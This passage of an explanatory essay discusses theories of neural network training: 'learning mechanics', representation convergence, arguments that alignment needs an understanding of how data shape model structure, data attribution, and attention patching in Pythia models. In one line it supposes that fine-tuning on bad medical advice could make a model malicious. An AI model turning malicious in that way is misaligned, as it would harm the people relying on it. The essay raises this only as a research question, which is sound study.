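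The theory gives *c* but not η₀, which engineers still have to find by trial. It describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the best settings stabilise at the modest widths engineers use. The rules for batch size are simpler. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training almost unchanged. With optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

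### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a physics of training, which they call "learning mechanics". They want a mathematical theory that starts from the training procedure, makes testable predictions, and is explicit about where it stops working. Their evidence includes solvable simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, and limits such as infinite width. They also cite scaling laws, the edge of stability, progress in understanding training settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

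The last of these includes similar internal representations. One way to compare two networks is to check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Researchers have found such similarities between networks with different seeds, widths and architectures. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that the better a language model performs, the more its representations resemble those of vision models. If this held in general, a theory developed for one network would probably apply to others. But work from 2026 found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Two copies of BERT could both represent which noun is the subject, but only one might use this information to answer.

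Many theorists also suspect that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it, if one couldn't get that benefit in any other way.

They compare their aims with those of statistical physics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The comparison suits the loss of a large model very well but the seed studies less well. A hospital that installs a speech recogniser gets the model from one particular run, and an accurate average over all possible runs may be a poor guide to the errors its patients will meet.

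Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They say that successful deep learning is recent, that it has provided new phenomena to explain and attracted people from other sciences, and that major sciences usually took decades too. This is a fair answer to the claim that the long wait proves a theory impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

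Others think language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time but point out that partial theories, such as µP, are already useful. They reply to critics who care only about high-level behaviour that deep learning can be studied as physics, biology or psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals the psychology. They accept that learning mechanics is furthest from the psychology. So the objection still largely holds for questions such as whether fine-tuning on bad medical advice will make a model malicious, at least until someone connects these levels.

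They answer the objection that we need a theory of data instead by saying that we need both, and they list the structure of natural data among their open problems. Much of the evidence on particular networks supports this. Edge detectors depend on the statistics of photographs, and the formula for a diffusion model's images requires the whole training set. They also consider the worry that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They expect human experts to remain involved, and argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read.

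### Whether alignment needs this understanding

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the stronger claim that aligning a language model, meaning getting it to try to do what people want, requires understanding how data shape its internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Two models can perform equally well in training while computing their answers differently, so tests can't guarantee safety in situations they don't cover. The researchers compare present practice to a chemical industry that can predict how much a reaction will yield without knowing the properties of the product.

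They consider the opposing view that trial and error is enough, since it has brought machine learning this far without much theory. They reply with the history of steam engines. Tinkering worked at first, but as engineers raised temperatures and pressures, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safe operation came to require thermodynamics. Powerful AI systems might likewise push the world into conditions unlike those in their training data. The steam engine example shows that theory can become necessary, but the theory came after the accidents, and the example doesn't show when AI systems would reach a similar stage.

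The other view is that such understanding is out of reach, so effort should go into policy and safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that fairly simple methods have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may quite plausibly be unattainable. Given that possibility, safeguards would be worth having whether or not the research succeeds.

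The seed studies support the researchers' claim that models with equal scores can behave differently, but they complicate the other half of the argument. When two runs on the same data behave differently, the data can't explain the difference, so even a full account of how data shape structure would have to allow for chance. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge. The model's own actions determine part of the data it learns from, so the dataset *S* in *f* = *A*(*S*) is no longer fixed before training.

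### Tracing the data and inspecting the model

Two other kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps. The first is training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The direct method is to remove an example, train again and compare the two models. Least squares doesn't require retraining, because the algebra gives the weight of each training output in a prediction. Some methods for neural networks use the neural tangent kernel to treat the network as approximately linear, so that similar algebra applies. Simon and colleagues count these methods among the practical benefits of theory.

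In the pneumonia example, a doctor who knows the algorithm knows in general that the model may learn misleading associations. With attribution, the doctor could trace one patient's surprisingly low predicted risk to the records of asthmatic patients that produced it. But if changing the random seed alone can change an output, comparing two training runs won't isolate the effect of a training example. Researchers then need to average over several runs, and those averages describe the algorithm better than they describe the model in use.

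To find out what a particular model has learned, someone has to examine that model. Researchers can do this from the outside, as when they use the sentences about doctors and lawyers to test which copies of BERT rely on word overlap. Baherwani and colleagues also looked inside Pythia models. For each task, they took the last saved version of a model that couldn't do it and the first that could, then copied attention patterns from the later version into the earlier one without changing its weights. With patterns from up to 16 attention heads (the separate attention steps that run side by side in each layer), the earlier version recovered most of the missing performance. In the repetition task, one important head attended to the previous token and another found the place to copy from. A researcher who knows how attention works could have guessed that a transformer might copy in this way, but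 would have had to inspect each training run to find out whether and when the model learned to.
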